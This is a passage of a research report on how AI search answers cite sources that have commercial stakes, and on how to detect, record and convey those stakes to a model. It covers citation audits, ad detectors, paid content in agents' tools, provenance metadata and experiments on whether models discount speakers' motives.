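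The difference is partly due to the questions. Yext tested four types of intent in four industries and took the consumer's location into account. A pharmacy's own page is a good source for its address and opening hours, but a ranking of the ten best smartphones needs a source that has compared them. Chen and Chen saw the same effect in their own data, where brand pages became more prominent for purchase queries such as "Buy iPhone 15 online".

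The definitions also differ. Yext's 86% consists of 44 points from brands' own websites and 42 from directory listings, which Yext counts as brand-controlled because a company can manage its own entry. The Toronto group's "earned" category includes Forbes and the financial comparison site NerdWallet. It also includes TechRadar, which was one of the sites that GPT and Claude cited most on consumer electronics and so raised their earned share. GetCited, however, found TechRadar and Forbes Advisor at the top of its commercial pages.

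The table applies the definitions to four pages, assuming that only the TechRadar page carries a commercial disclosure.

| Page | Minuttia and Convex Works | GetCited | Chen and Chen | Yext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopify's ranking of shop software | Self-promotional | Not commercial | Brand | Brand-controlled |
| TechRadar's laptop ranking, with commission links | Not self-promotional | Commercial | Earned | Not brand-controlled |
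| A restaurant's entry in an online directory | Not a listicle | Not commercial | Earned or social | Brand-controlled |
| A hobbyist's copy of Shopify's ranking | Not self-promotional | Not commercial | Earned or social | Not brand-controlled |

All four audits classify the page or the site, but whether a source has a stake depends on the claim. The restaurant's entry is the best source for its opening hours and should not be discounted for them, yet it raises Yext's total. The hobbyist's copy should get no more weight than Shopify's original, but none of the audits would count it as interested.

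Other conflicting headlines have similar explanations. Muck Rack, which sells public relations software, put the earned share of AI citations at 84%, but Moraru (2026), in *Earned Media and AI Citations*, notes that this includes Wikipedia, government and academic sources as well as journalism. On business software, Jarboe (2026), in *Product Pages Get 24% Of AI Citations, Reddit & YouTube 4%*, reports a study by the marketing agency Ten Speed in which product pages had nearly six times as many citations as Reddit. The search consultant Aleyda Solis found that social and community sites supplied 45.7% of sources for subscription software, but her percentage covers only the top third-party sources, weighted by mentions, so it excludes the vendors' own pages, which lead Ten Speed's count.

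An audit with a clear definition can still mislabel sources. Żatuchin (2026), in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, examined 131,512 citations in answers about 66 brands in 12 languages, and classified 17.6% as leading to sites associated with the brand. The remaining 82.4% are not necessarily independent, because they range from Wikipedia to sites that the classifier failed to recognise. The original labels had assigned only one of Gemini's 23,032 citations to a company website, because Gemini's links ran through a Google redirect address that hid the publisher. After recovering the site names from another field, Żatuchin counted 1,477, or 6.4%. The revised paper also withdraws an earlier estimate that brands owned 14.3% of the cited sources, because the calculation could not be reproduced.

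### The website and the API give different sources

Many audits question a model through its API, the connection that developers' programs use, which is cheaper and easier to control than the consumer website. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), academics at Maastricht, Utrecht and Zurich, tested whether the API gives the same results as the website. They took 117 shopping questions that people had typed into chatbots and asked each one three times in each of five ways: on the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, through the two companies' APIs, and in Google Search to obtain AI Overviews. The 1,755 attempts produced 1,536 answers, and most of the Google searches returned no AI Overview.

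The researchers sent each question to the API a fraction of a second after the website had answered it. ChatGPT's website and API shared only 12.0% of their combined source domains on average, and in 60.9% of pairs of answers they shared none. For Gemini, the average overlap was 14.8%.

The types of source differed too. ChatGPT's API cited more manufacturers, such as Nvidia and Asus, while its website cited more technology publishers, such as TechRadar. An audit through the API could therefore overstate how often ChatGPT's users see manufacturers' pages and understate how often they see reviews that earn commissions. The share of answers that showed YouTube was 44 percentage points higher through Gemini's API than on its website. The websites and APIs may have been running different models, so the method of access may not be the only cause.

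On the consumer side, editorial and review sites made up 56.7% of the domains displayed by ChatGPT and 45.2% of those displayed by Gemini. In AI Overviews, the shares were 25.4% for editorial and review sites, 17.8% for retailers and marketplaces, and 16.1% for manufacturers and brands. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call these shares exploratory because a language model assigned the categories and they checked only a sample of the assignments. The study also covers only the Netherlands and users who were not logged in.

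The Toronto group used APIs in 2025, so its earned shares describe those models and connections better than what a shopper sees today. Ordinary search results are also a poor substitute for what AI tools show. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran 55,936 queries through six AI search tools, Google and Bing, using a browser as a consumer would. Of the domains returned, 37% appeared only in the AI answers and 38% in both AI and traditional results. The AI tools cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 on a page of search results, and all except ChatGPT tended to cite less popular sites.

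This comparison is large but provides little evidence about interested sources. Most of its queries came from trending topics, with entertainment, society and sport the largest categories. Zhang and colleagues rated news sites for credibility and political leaning and checked domains for malware, but did not record who gained from a claim.

### How to run a count

The first requirement is a set of questions that people really ask. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected 2,528 requests for commercial advice from two public collections of chatbot conversations, and submitted their sample with the original spelling. The users in those collections lean towards technology, but at least their questions don't start from a list of vendors.

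Auditors should also avoid adding "please cite your sources" to their test questions. Everything-PR's *Ask ChatGPT for Sources* (2026), a small pilot by a public relations trade site, found a different top brand in 7 of 32 shopping tests when the user asked for sources. That may be partly chance, since ChatGPT's picks vary even without that request. In the academic audit, two runs of an identical question had only about 18% of their combined products in common, although inconsistent product names make that figure somewhat too low.

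Each question therefore needs several runs, spread over hours or days. The academics saw an average of 2.65 domains per question on ChatGPT's website after one request and 5.56 after three. But runs of the same question are not independent observations, because a question that returns vendors' pages once will probably return them again. The margin of error should therefore come from resampling whole questions rather than single citations. For a fixed budget, adding questions usually improves an overall estimate more than adding repeats does.

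The auditor should use the consumer website and record the date, country, login status and which links were collected. AI Overviews, for example, have citations in the text and a longer list in a side panel. GetCited's 19 sources per ChatGPT answer and the academics' roughly three pages can hardly be counts of the same thing. The auditor should also resolve redirect addresses before labelling pages, and count advertisements separately. Bernstein (2026), in *You can buy the slot. You cannot buy the citation*, cites a study of 50,006 commercial prompts in which 96% of ChatGPT's advertisers were not among the sources of the answer beside their advertisement. Bernstein's firm sells link building, which competes with advertising as a way to gain visibility.

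To label a citation, the auditor first records what the answer takes from the cited page, then who published the page and whether that publisher gains if readers believe that particular claim. A citation of Shopify's list counts as harmless if the answer takes only the price from it, but as interested if the answer takes the description "easiest". Labelling is fairly quick for Gemini, which attaches its links to particular passages. ChatGPT's website attaches links to the answer as a whole, so the auditor has to read each page and look for what the answer might have used.

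Two people should independently label a sample and resolve their disagreements before a language model labels the rest. The sample must be large enough to reveal errors. Scrunch checked 30 of its self-promoting lists by hand and found 29 correctly classified, but that result is compatible with a true accuracy of about 83%.

Labellers will not be able to classify some pages. Trellner Research's *Three sites made 215,128 "best software" pages for AI. Perplexity cites them* (2026) collected 7,534 citations from Perplexity's API on 2 September 2026, and 59.8% led to sites outside the 100,000 most visited. Three of those sites, apparently under common control, had published the 215,128 machine-generated pages. When labellers can't tell who profits from such a site, they should label it "unknown", and the published result should report the unknown share separately from the independent share.

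### Whether the page changed the answer

Counting citations can mismeasure a model's reliance on sources, because the model may cite a page it ignored or rely on one it didn't cite. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues queried ChatGPT's API, it returned an average of 37 pages per question and cited about three. The data don't show what the rest contributed to the answers.

An AI assistant can cite a company's list but recommend a competitor from that same list. *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires* (Makosiewicz, 2026) found some cases of this in a small study that tracked self-promotional pages in ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot from February 2026. Makosiewicz works for Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, including the tool used for the tracking. Pages that the assistants found but did not cite backfired the most, and most citations appeared only on some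 days. *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* (Ray, June 2026) had already described the same split between citation and recommendation in Google's AI answers.

A model would behave this way if it discounted the vendor's opinion of itself but used the rest of the list, or if the competitor's name had appeared more often in its training data. A citation count would record an interested source in both cases.

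Scrunch came closest to measuring an effect. It compared answers that cited a brand's list with answers from the same assistant to the same prompt that did not. Rijo reports that the assistants recommended the brand in about 4% of answers without the citation and 7% of answers with it. They mentioned the brand at all in 19% of answers without the citation and 39% with it. In 63.9% of answers that cited a self-promoting list, the assistant recommended no brand.

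A brand that was becoming more popular might gain citations and recommendations together. To check for this, Scrunch set aside every answer that cited the list and divided the rest by whether a later answer to the same question cited it. A later citation cannot influence an earlier answer, so any difference between the two groups must have another cause. The difference was a quarter to a third as large as the original one. Rijo estimates that the citation itself accounts for the rest, about two percentage points.

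This check would detect a brand's gradual rise but not cases where, within a single answer, the recommendation leads to the source. Minuttia and Convex Works found that 71% of ChatGPT's searches name exactly one product, and that 92% of its searches within a single site go to a vendor's own website. If ChatGPT was already likely to recommend a product before searching, it may search for that product by name and find the vendor's list. The list would then accompany the recommendation without having caused it. Many of the questions in that study named a product themselves, so it is unclear how often a likely recommendation prompts the search.

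To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to control what the model reads. The experimenter gives the model the same question and the same retrieved pages many times, includes the vendor's list in half the runs, and compares how often the model recommends the vendor with and without it. The consumer websites don't allow this, so the experimenter has to use an API or run a model directly. The pages still have to come from the consumer website for the result to apply to what shoppers see.

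## Finding out who stands behind a page and recording it for the model

An auditor with a few hundred citations can look up each publisher by hand, but a retrieval system has to identify the publishers of millions of pages, mostly before anyone asks a question, and then pass what it finds to the model along with the text.

The system should store relationships instead of verdicts about who has a stake. "Shopify sells the first product on this list" is a fact that a program can establish once and keep. Whether that relationship gives Shopify a stake depends on the claim, and the relevant claim isn't known until a user asks a question.

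The quickest checks can run on every page. Slower ones, such as tracing a company's owners, make sense only for pages that the search returns often or for questions where a mistake could do real harm.

### Disclosure phrases and paid links

A program can search each page for phrases such as "affiliate link", "paid partnership" or "we may earn a commission", in every language the index covers. This finds the publishers who follow the disclosure rules, but many don't. *Turning Trust to Transactions* (2026) found that most YouTube videos with affiliate links failed to meet the Federal Trade Commission's standards. Compliance was modestly better when the company behind the links published guidelines for creators.

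The lack of a disclosure is therefore weak evidence of independence. Suppose 30% of the reviews in an index involve a paid relationship, and the reviewers disclose it 16% of the time, the rate that Minuttia and Convex Works found for self-promotional listicles. A review without a disclosure still has a 26% chance of involving one.

Phrase searches also wrongly flag many pages. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, searched for advertising in software packages that connect AI agents to outside tools. The term "ad" matched Active Directory, a Microsoft product, "commission" matched the European Commission, and "sponsor" matched the sponsors of clinical trials. Of the 2,037 flagged packages, only 96 (5%) added paid content by default. Another 427 were tools for managing advertising campaigns. A matched phrase can also be part of a denial, such as "no paid placement",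 so the researchers kept a separate list of denials.

Affiliate links are usually better evidence than disclosure phrases because a reviewer can leave out the disclosure and still get paid, but needs the link to earn a commission. The shop has to know who sent the customer, so the link normally contains an identifier, such as `tag` in Amazon's links or `awinaffid` in those of the affiliate network Awin. Checking for these identifiers also works in any language.

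It misses flat fees, free products, discount codes read out in a video, and links that first go through the reviewer's own site, where a redirect adds the identifier. Pouryousef and colleagues collected 6,499 paid links from agents' tools, and 41.0% of them went through a redirect of this kind, which hid their destination. Opening a link would reveal the destination, but the researchers opened none of them because an advertiser can be charged for the click. Ad blockers' lists help little. EasyList, a widely used one, matched 4.5% of the links because it mainly blocks whole hosts, and blocking these hosts would also block the shops' ordinary pages.

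Phrases and identifiers therefore work best as a filter. A language model can then check the flagged pages against a written definition of paid content. Pouryousef and colleagues had language models classify the packages in two separate passes, which agreed on 68 of 76 packages with ads. The researchers settled the other eight by reading the code.

### Matching the publisher to the product

A vendor's own product list often contains no paid link or disclosure, but a program can detect the vendor's stake by extracting the product names from the page and comparing them with the site's name.

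Exact matching fails when a company publishes under another name, as happened with Peec AI's method. A better program uses a table that links each product to its maker and each maker to all of its websites. Wikidata, a free database that volunteers maintain, has much of this information for well-known brands but little for a software company founded last year. Brand names that are also ordinary words, such as Notion or Monday, cause false matches unless the program compares web domains as well as text.

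Some interested parties have no product on the list. An agency that builds Shopify stores gains if readers choose Shopify, but its name matches nothing on the list. The program would have to read the agency's description of its services, which is usually on the same website and easy for a language model to interpret.

### Registers of owners, funders and payments

Company registers can reveal a stake when the names differ. Companies House, the British register, lists the people who hold more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes. Companies listed on US stock exchanges name their significant subsidiaries in their annual reports. Searching these records might connect the trampoline manufacturer in the Federal Trade Commission's example to its "independent" institute. The search would fail if the institute were a website with no company behind it, or if an employee had registered it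 privately. Web domain registration records used to help, but since 2018 most have hidden the owner's name.

For research papers, the natural starting point is the author's employer. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) converted 58,687 papers on natural language processing to structured text, extracted every affiliation and compared it with patterns for companies ("GmbH", "Corporation", "OpenAI") and for universities and other non-profit institutions. In 27.65% of the papers, at least one author had a company affiliation, and in 2024 the share was more than one in three. The patterns assigned a label to 99.62% of affiliations, though this figure doesn't show how many of the labels were correct.

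Bosten and Kleinberg count every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, but for a retrieval system an affiliation only suggests that an author may have one. A Google employee has a stake in a comparison of Google's model with its rivals, but probably none in a paper on Finnish grammar. Affiliations also don't show when a professor consults for a company, owns its shares or runs a laboratory on its grants. Only a declaration would reveal those ties, and Bosten and Kleinberg note that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences in natural language processing, did not require one.

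Medical journals generally publish a declaration of the authors' interests, usually under a standard heading such as "Competing interests" that a program can find easily. Interpreting the declaration is harder. Authors may list fees from nine companies, and the program then has to find out which of them makes the drug in the trial and which makes a competing one. Authors also leave out some ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that most of the industry ties they traced in social media research did not appear in the papers.

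For doctors in the United States, a program can compare the declaration with Open Payments, a federal database. Makers of drugs and medical devices must report what they give to doctors, some other clinicians and teaching hospitals, including consulting fees, meals, research money and shares. The database therefore contains payments that the recipients never mentioned. It doesn't cover most scientists without a clinical licence or anyone practising abroad, and payments appear only the year after a company makes them. Papers don't include the identification numbers that doctors have in the database, so the program has to match people by name, speciality and city. It could mistakenly attribute one Dr. Smith's consulting income to another, so a match on the name alone should get low confidence.

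### Classifiers for advertising without a label

If a page has no disclosure, no paid link and no recognisable owner, the wording is the only evidence left. Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise advertising from its wording, but the most thoroughly tested ones detect ads in chatbot answers, not on web pages. *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024) supplied the first training data. The researchers collected answers from AI search engines, used a language model to insert an advertisement into some of them, and recorded exactly which characters it added.

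Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026*, a research contest, uses a newer dataset of the same kind. Entrants must detect the ad, mark its start and end, and remove it without damaging the answer. In one example, a user asks for a cheap cold brew coffee maker. The answer contains three recommendations, then a question about whether the user also wants cold brew on the go, and praise for a tea company's bottle.

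In the contest's 2025 round, the best entry had an F1 score of 0.77. F1 is an average of precision, the share of flagged answers that contain an ad, and recall, the share of ads the classifier flags. A small neural network called MiniLM, trained on the 2024 data, found only 48% of the ads.

In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained MiniLM on the newer data, and it then detected 94% of the ads in a similar test. The difference plausibly arises because a classifier learns patterns specific to the models and prompts used to generate its training ads.

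Heineking and colleagues tested this by writing new prompts for the ads. Some prompts asked for open promotion and others for covert ads, such as ones that mention the product as one option among several. The prompts also asked for either emotional appeals or factual reasons. The researchers generated each style with both the original language models and newer ones. Covert ads with factual reasons, written by the newer models, were the hardest for most of the detectors to find.

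| Detector | Recall on the original kind of ad | Recall on covert, factual ads from newer models |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labelling each token | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| BERT, labelling each token | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, judging pairs of sentences | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| MiniLM, judging pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, using word lists | 91.4% | 43.0% |

The best detector learned to label every token as part of the product's name, the advertiser's name, other advertising text or none of these. It is far smaller than the models that write the answers, so a search company could feasibly run it on a whole index.

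False alarms matter more in an index than in the test, where 31% of the answers contained ads. The test results imply that the best detector wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the clean answers and MiniLM about 1%. If one page in a hundred contained a hidden ad, about 82% of the best detector's flags would be correct, compared with about 48% of MiniLM's, even with ads of the original kind.

A record also needs the advertiser's name, which the detectors are worse at finding. Heineking and colleagues scored the best detector on how accurately it marked the product, the advertiser and the remaining ad text. Its F1 was 0.80 on the original ads and 0.69 on the covert, factual ads from newer models.

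These scores probably overstate how well the detectors would find claims from interested parties on the web. A language model had inserted each ad into an answer about something else, which left a break in the text that a fully sponsored review wouldn't have. The "clean" examples are real answers that Perplexity, Microsoft Copilot and similar services gave to mostly commercial questions, and the dataset labelled them as free of ads even if they repeated a vendor's praise of its own product from a retrieved page. A classifier trained on these labels learns to ignore such praise, which a stake detector should find.

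Transcripts of podcasts and videos may be better training material, because they contain sponsored segments that creators wrote for real advertisers. Heineking and colleagues cite several studies that have used transcripts this way. A developer would still need a few hundred hand-labelled web pages to measure how well the training worked.

### Paid content in agents' tools

Models increasingly get information from tools as well as web pages. An agent may call a shopping service or a travel database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software, and the response goes straight into its context. Whoever runs the MCP server, the software that answers the call, can include paid content in the response.

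In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues looked for such content on all the public servers they could find. They contacted 332,130 addresses, of which 101,363 responded and listed what they offered. They then called hundreds of thousands of tools that only retrieve information, using questions a language model had written for each tool. Language models classified the results. Only 579 servers (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 of those returned ads in response to the questions.

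The ads often gave the agent no indication that anyone had paid for them. The researchers looked for five kinds of disclosure that US and European rules call for.

| Disclosure in the tool's response | Share of 6,499 ads |
|---|---|
| Name of the advertiser | 30.0% |
| The commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| An explicit "sponsored" label | 9.3% |
| Separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
| Why the user is getting this ad | 5.5% |
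| None of these | 42.2% |

Ads with a dedicated data field for the disclosure averaged three of the five, compared with 1.17 for ads labeled only in the running text. The researchers point out that this difference is partly automatic, because a dedicated field always provides a label and sets the ad apart.

The ads also changed with the question. When the researchers repeated a question, they received nearly the same ads, but when they kept the topic and added an intention to buy, the overlap fell by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. A system therefore can't examine a server once and keep a list of its paid results, so the disclosure has to come with each item.

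Pouryousef and colleagues propose this as an addition to MCP. Every paid item would have a field containing a sponsored flag, the advertiser, the reason for selection, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. A chat application could then show the label to the user even if the model leaves it out of the answer. Advertising networks could not solve the problem alone, because the operator had inserted the ads on about half of the 226 servers, mostly as affiliate links. Operators would have to fill in the field truthfully, though an application could check their entries against the identifiers in the links.

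The true number of servers with ads is higher. Another 159,724 addresses required a login, and fewer than half of the suitable tools gave a usable result. The researchers sampled the servers they had not fully classified and estimate that 496 return ads. The percentage is also low because they counted something as an ad only if it showed a sign of a paid relationship, which excludes a company's server that recommends only the company's own products. Even if a tool had delivered Shopify's ranking of itself, it would not have been among the 579.

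Someone could also pay the search company for a better position in its index, and the promoted page would look no different. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that detecting this would require access to the index or the ranking scores, which outsiders usually don't have.

### What existing metadata can carry

Several standards provide *provenance metadata*, meaning structured information about who wrote, owns or funded a document. A system can collect this metadata before trying methods that take more work, although none of the standards was designed to show a language model that a source has a stake in a claim.

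| Standard | What it can carry | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| `rel="sponsored"` on a link | The fact that someone paid for the link | Who paid, and for what |
| schema.org `sponsor` and `funder` | The name of a person or organisation that gave financial support | Whether the supporter sells a product on the page |
| Crossref funding data | Funders and grant numbers for a research paper | The authors' fees and shares |
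| PubMed conflict-of-interest field | The authors' declaration, in their own words | Anything the authors didn't declare |
| C2PA content credentials | A signed history of who or what made and edited a file | Payments and motives |

Google introduced the `rel="sponsored"` attribute in 2019 so that website owners could mark paid links and its search engine would not count them as recommendations. Some advertising networks for agents now use it, and Pouryousef and colleagues included it among their signs of an ad. The attribute appears only in the page's code, and many retrieval systems delete it when they convert pages to plain text for storage, so a program has to read it before the conversion.

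Schema.org is a shared vocabulary that website owners use to describe their pages to search engines. Besides `sponsor` and `funder`, it has fields for the publisher, the product under review and that product's brand. If the brand and the publisher are the same company, the company is reviewing its own product, even when the sponsor field is empty. An organisation can also describe its ownership and funding in a separate field. Website owners fill in these fields themselves and nobody checks them, so an admission of sponsorship is much better evidence than a blank.

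Most academic publishers register their papers with Crossref, whose records can identify a funder by a unique number, which avoids confusion between similarly named companies. But publishers supply the data unevenly, and a missing funder may mean only that nobody entered it. Since 2017, PubMed, the US government's index of medical research, has displayed conflict-of-interest statements when publishers provide them. A program can then use the statement without having to extract it from the paper, though it still has to interpret it.

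Content credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. Software or a camera attaches a cryptographic signature to a file, and any later change to the file breaks the signature unless the editor records and signs it. A credential on Shopify's list could prove that Shopify published it and that nobody had altered it since, but it would not show whether Shopify deserves first place. A developer who treats "verified" as "trustworthy" might give an advertisement extra weight because its origin is certain. Developers should instead use credentials to make the author field of a record more reliable.

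### Ratings of whole publishers

Some companies sell ready-made judgements about publishers. NewsGuard, a US firm, employs journalists to rate news and information sites from 0 to 100. NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, now shows these scores next to the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. When ChatGPT cited the Russian state news agency TASS in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, the extension showed a score of 15. The extension adds the score after ChatGPT has written its answer, so the score can't affect how the model uses the source in that answer.

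Even if a model received the score, the score would provide little information about a site's stake in a claim. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine criteria that a site either passes or fails. The largest share of the points, 22, is for not publishing seriously false or misleading content. Disclosing ownership and financing and labelling advertising are worth 7.5 points each, and revealing who is in charge, including their conflicts of interest, is worth 5. A site that failed these last three criteria but passed the rest would score 80, which NewsGuard calls "Generally Credible".

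A site can also meet some of the criteria by disclosing a stake, even though it still has one. A review site that lives on commissions passes the advertising criterion if it clearly says so on the page. That is reasonable for a rating of journalistic practice, but the commissions still give the site a reason to recommend buying something. NewsGuard does penalise hidden stakes. One of its examples of irresponsible reporting is a campaign-owned site that attacks other candidates without disclosing the connection. If such a site failed the 18-point criterion on responsible reporting and the three on disclosure but no others, it would score 62, or "Credible with Exceptions".

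The *Pennsylvania News Integrity Report* applies the same criteria to the state's news sites. More than 99% of the sites avoided repeatedly publishing false content, but only 45% disclosed their ownership and financing, and 69% clearly labelled advertising. A system that relied on the sites themselves for the owner's name would not find it for more than half of them.

A single score for a domain also cannot distinguish between claims. On one website, a newspaper may report independently on a hospital, carry a sponsored article about a clinic, and earn commissions on its mattress reviews. Lowering the newspaper's score because of the mattress reviews would make the model discount the hospital story too. Keeping the score high would give the sponsored article the same credibility as the newspaper's own reporting. NewsGuard also offers a chatbot that answers only from 12,000 publishers NewsGuard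 considers reliable. This may work well for news, but a similar filter for shopping questions would remove most vendors' pages, including the prices on them.

Coverage is another limit. According to *News Reliability Ratings*, NewsGuard covers more than 35,000 sources, which together account for over 95% of online engagement with news. But questions about software lead to a different part of the web, including the many little-visited sites in Trellner Research's sample. For publishers that NewsGuard does cover, its descriptive fields are probably more useful than its score for detecting stakes. NewsGuard sells more than 30 of these fields about each publisher, including ownership, and a program can copy them into its own record.

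### A record for a sponsored review

In this invented example, a coffee blogger named Dana Reyes reviews an espresso machine called the Duo. Its maker, Halden, gave Reyes the machine and a fee. Reyes also earns a commission when readers buy any machine through the links on the page. The page needs two entries because the two payments reward different things.

| Field | The maker's fee | The shop's commission |
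|---|---|---|
| Author | Dana Reyes | Dana Reyes |
| Funder | Halden | An online shop |
| Product | Halden Duo | All seven machines with links on the page |
| Type of relation | Fee and free product for a review | Share of each sale |
| Evidence for the relation | Last line of the page: "Halden sent me the Duo and paid for my time" | The shop's affiliate identifier in all seven links |
| Confidence | 0.97 | 0.99 |

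Halden's fee gives Reyes a reason to praise the Duo over its rivals, while the commission gives her a reason to recommend buying any of the machines. With only a single field marked "sponsored: yes", the model couldn't tell these incentives apart, and it might discount her comparison of two rival machines as heavily as her praise for the Duo. Neither payment gives much reason to doubt her measurement of the water tank.

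The evidence field should contain the actual words or link, so that a person or another model can check the entry. Touché's labels similarly record the advertiser, the product and the ad's position in the text. The confidence is the probability that the relationship exists, not a measure of how much it biased the review. A developer can estimate this probability by checking a sample of entries by hand. If 97 of 100 fees the program read from disclosures turn out to be real, 0.97 is a fair value for such entries. An entry based only on the word "sponsor" should have a much lower value.

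A record should also list the checks that found nothing. "No affiliate links, no disclosure, owner not checked" is more useful than an empty field, which a model could easily treat as a sign of independence. The record should include the date of the checks, because Reyes might join an affiliate programme next month or Halden might buy the blog.

All of this is useless if the record doesn't reach the model. Suppose the review is 2,700 tokens long and the system splits it into 512-token windows, each overlapping the next by half. Only the last of the ten windows contains the line about Halden's payment. Three windows picked at random would include that line 30% of the time, but the real chance is lower because the system selects windows for their relevance to the question. The model would probably receive something like "the Duo makes the most even espresso of any machine under $700", with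 no sign that Halden paid for the review.

The remedy is to store the record once for the whole page and give every window the page's identifier. When the system assembles the context, it looks up the record and places a short note before each window from that page: "Halden, the maker of the Duo, paid for this review. The author also earns commissions on all the machines listed." The system should leave this note out of the text it turns into vectors for search, because the note would change which questions the window matches. A search engine can also use the record earlier, as a weight in its ranking.

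The note adds about 30 tokens per window, and the full table can stay in the database, where the model can request it if the answer depends on the details. A page that copies Reyes's review should inherit her record, even though the person who copied it received nothing from Halden.

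## Testing whether a model takes the speaker's motive into account

A note that Halden paid for the review is useful only if the model then gives the review less weight. Wu and colleagues tested whether models adjust for a speaker's motive, an ability called motivational vigilance, in three experiments ranging from a guessing game to real advertisements. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on 2026 models, so the scores may not apply to current systems. Two studies from late 2026 test newer models in other ways.

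### Advice and spied answers

The first experiment adapts a psychology game for two players. Each picture contains blue and yellow circles, and the players work out how many more blue circles there are than yellow. Player 1 gets 20 easy pictures. Player 2 gets harder pictures with the same answers, makes a guess, then learns a number from Player 1 and may revise the guess. The number is either advice Player 1 chose to send or Player 1's own answer, which Player 2 has "spied". In some games both players win a dollar if either is right. In others only the player with more correct answers is paid, so Player 1 can gain by misleading Player 2.

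The researchers measured how far the second guess moved towards Player 1's number. A player who first guesses 4, learns of a 10 and settles on 6 has moved a third of the way. In the original experiment, people moved 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards spied answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also moved less towards advice than towards spied answers, and both models moved further when the players shared the winnings than when the players competed. The payoffs affected the models more than they affected people.

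When Wu and colleagues asked the models to reason in writing first, the models moved further towards both kinds of number, more than 60% of the way in three of four cases. The researchers see this as a sign that reasoning can increase trust. But a large move may have been sensible, because the models' first guesses were right only 18% to 44% of the time and Player 1 had the easier pictures.

The instructions also told Player 2 that advice does not have to be honest, and that spying always reveals Player 1's actual guess, even if it was wrong. The experiment therefore shows that models can use such a warning, but retrieved pages rarely come with one.

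### Sixteen speakers with something to gain

In the second experiment, models answer the questionnaires about credit cards, houses and drugs that Oktar and colleagues gave to people, with the same 16 combinations of speaker and payment. In the drug scenario, the speaker is a doctor found online, a recommended doctor, a friend who is a doctor or the patient's mother. The drug's maker has paid the speaker between $0 and $10,000 for prescribing it.

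The researchers asked for three ratings from 0 to 100, each in a separate conversation:

- The trust score is how much the speaker cares about the listener's well-being compared with their own.
- The incentive score is how good the payment would be for the speaker.
- The influence score is how good the model considers the recommended option, compared with the alternatives, after the recommendation.

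They put each language model's trust and incentive scores into the rational model of vigilance, which predicts how much each speaker should influence the listener. They then compared these predictions with the language model's influence scores.

| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
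| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The larger models that answered without a long reasoning phase did best. The three reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) did worse, especially when they were helping a user. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when the prompt cast it as the person receiving the recommendation, but −0.14 when a user described the same conversation and asked for an opinion. A retrieval-augmented model is usually helping a user, so the second score is more relevant.

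A high correlation shows that a model is consistent with its own opinions of the speakers, because the rational model takes those opinions as inputs. A model that considered every salesman selfless and believed whatever salesmen said could score well. The correlation also can't show whether the discount is large enough, for the same reason as in the studies of people. It can't show whether the model's beliefs about the product are correct either, because the credit card and the drug are imaginary.

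A model could also score high by following the crude rule "more stake, less trust". In all three scenarios the speaker is paid for persuading the listener, and none includes the shared rewards that Oktar and colleagues used to distinguish this rule from the rational model. The format also makes a high score easier. Each model rated all 16 speakers in one conversation, and only the speaker and the payment changed, so it was obvious what the ratings should depend on. A model answering a shopping question reads a given review once, without 15 variations for comparison.

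### Real sponsorship segments

For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues randomly sampled 300 sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, using a database in which viewers mark where the advertising starts and ends. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B received the video's title, the channel's name and description, and a transcript of the segment. The models rated the product's quality and how good the deal was for the channel. For the trust score, they rated, without the transcript, how much the YouTuber cared about viewers.

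The correlations with the rational model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. The models' assessments of a product were almost unrelated to their assessments of the person promoting it or of what that person stood to gain.

The weak correlation could mean that the models ignored the motive, but there are other possible explanations. Every segment was an advertisement, so the motives may have varied too little for a strong correlation to appear. The researchers also collected only one answer per segment, which gives noisier results than the 40 runs per setting they used for most models in the second experiment. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models may have considered how competent the speaker was, which the rational model leaves out.

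Removing brand names may also have added noise. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the names with descriptions so that the models could not use prior information about a product. But the examples in GPT-4o's instructions replace NordVPN with "a leading virtual private network service" and Squarespace with "a popular website-building platform". If GPT-4o followed these examples, some descriptions added praise that wasn't in the original advertisement.

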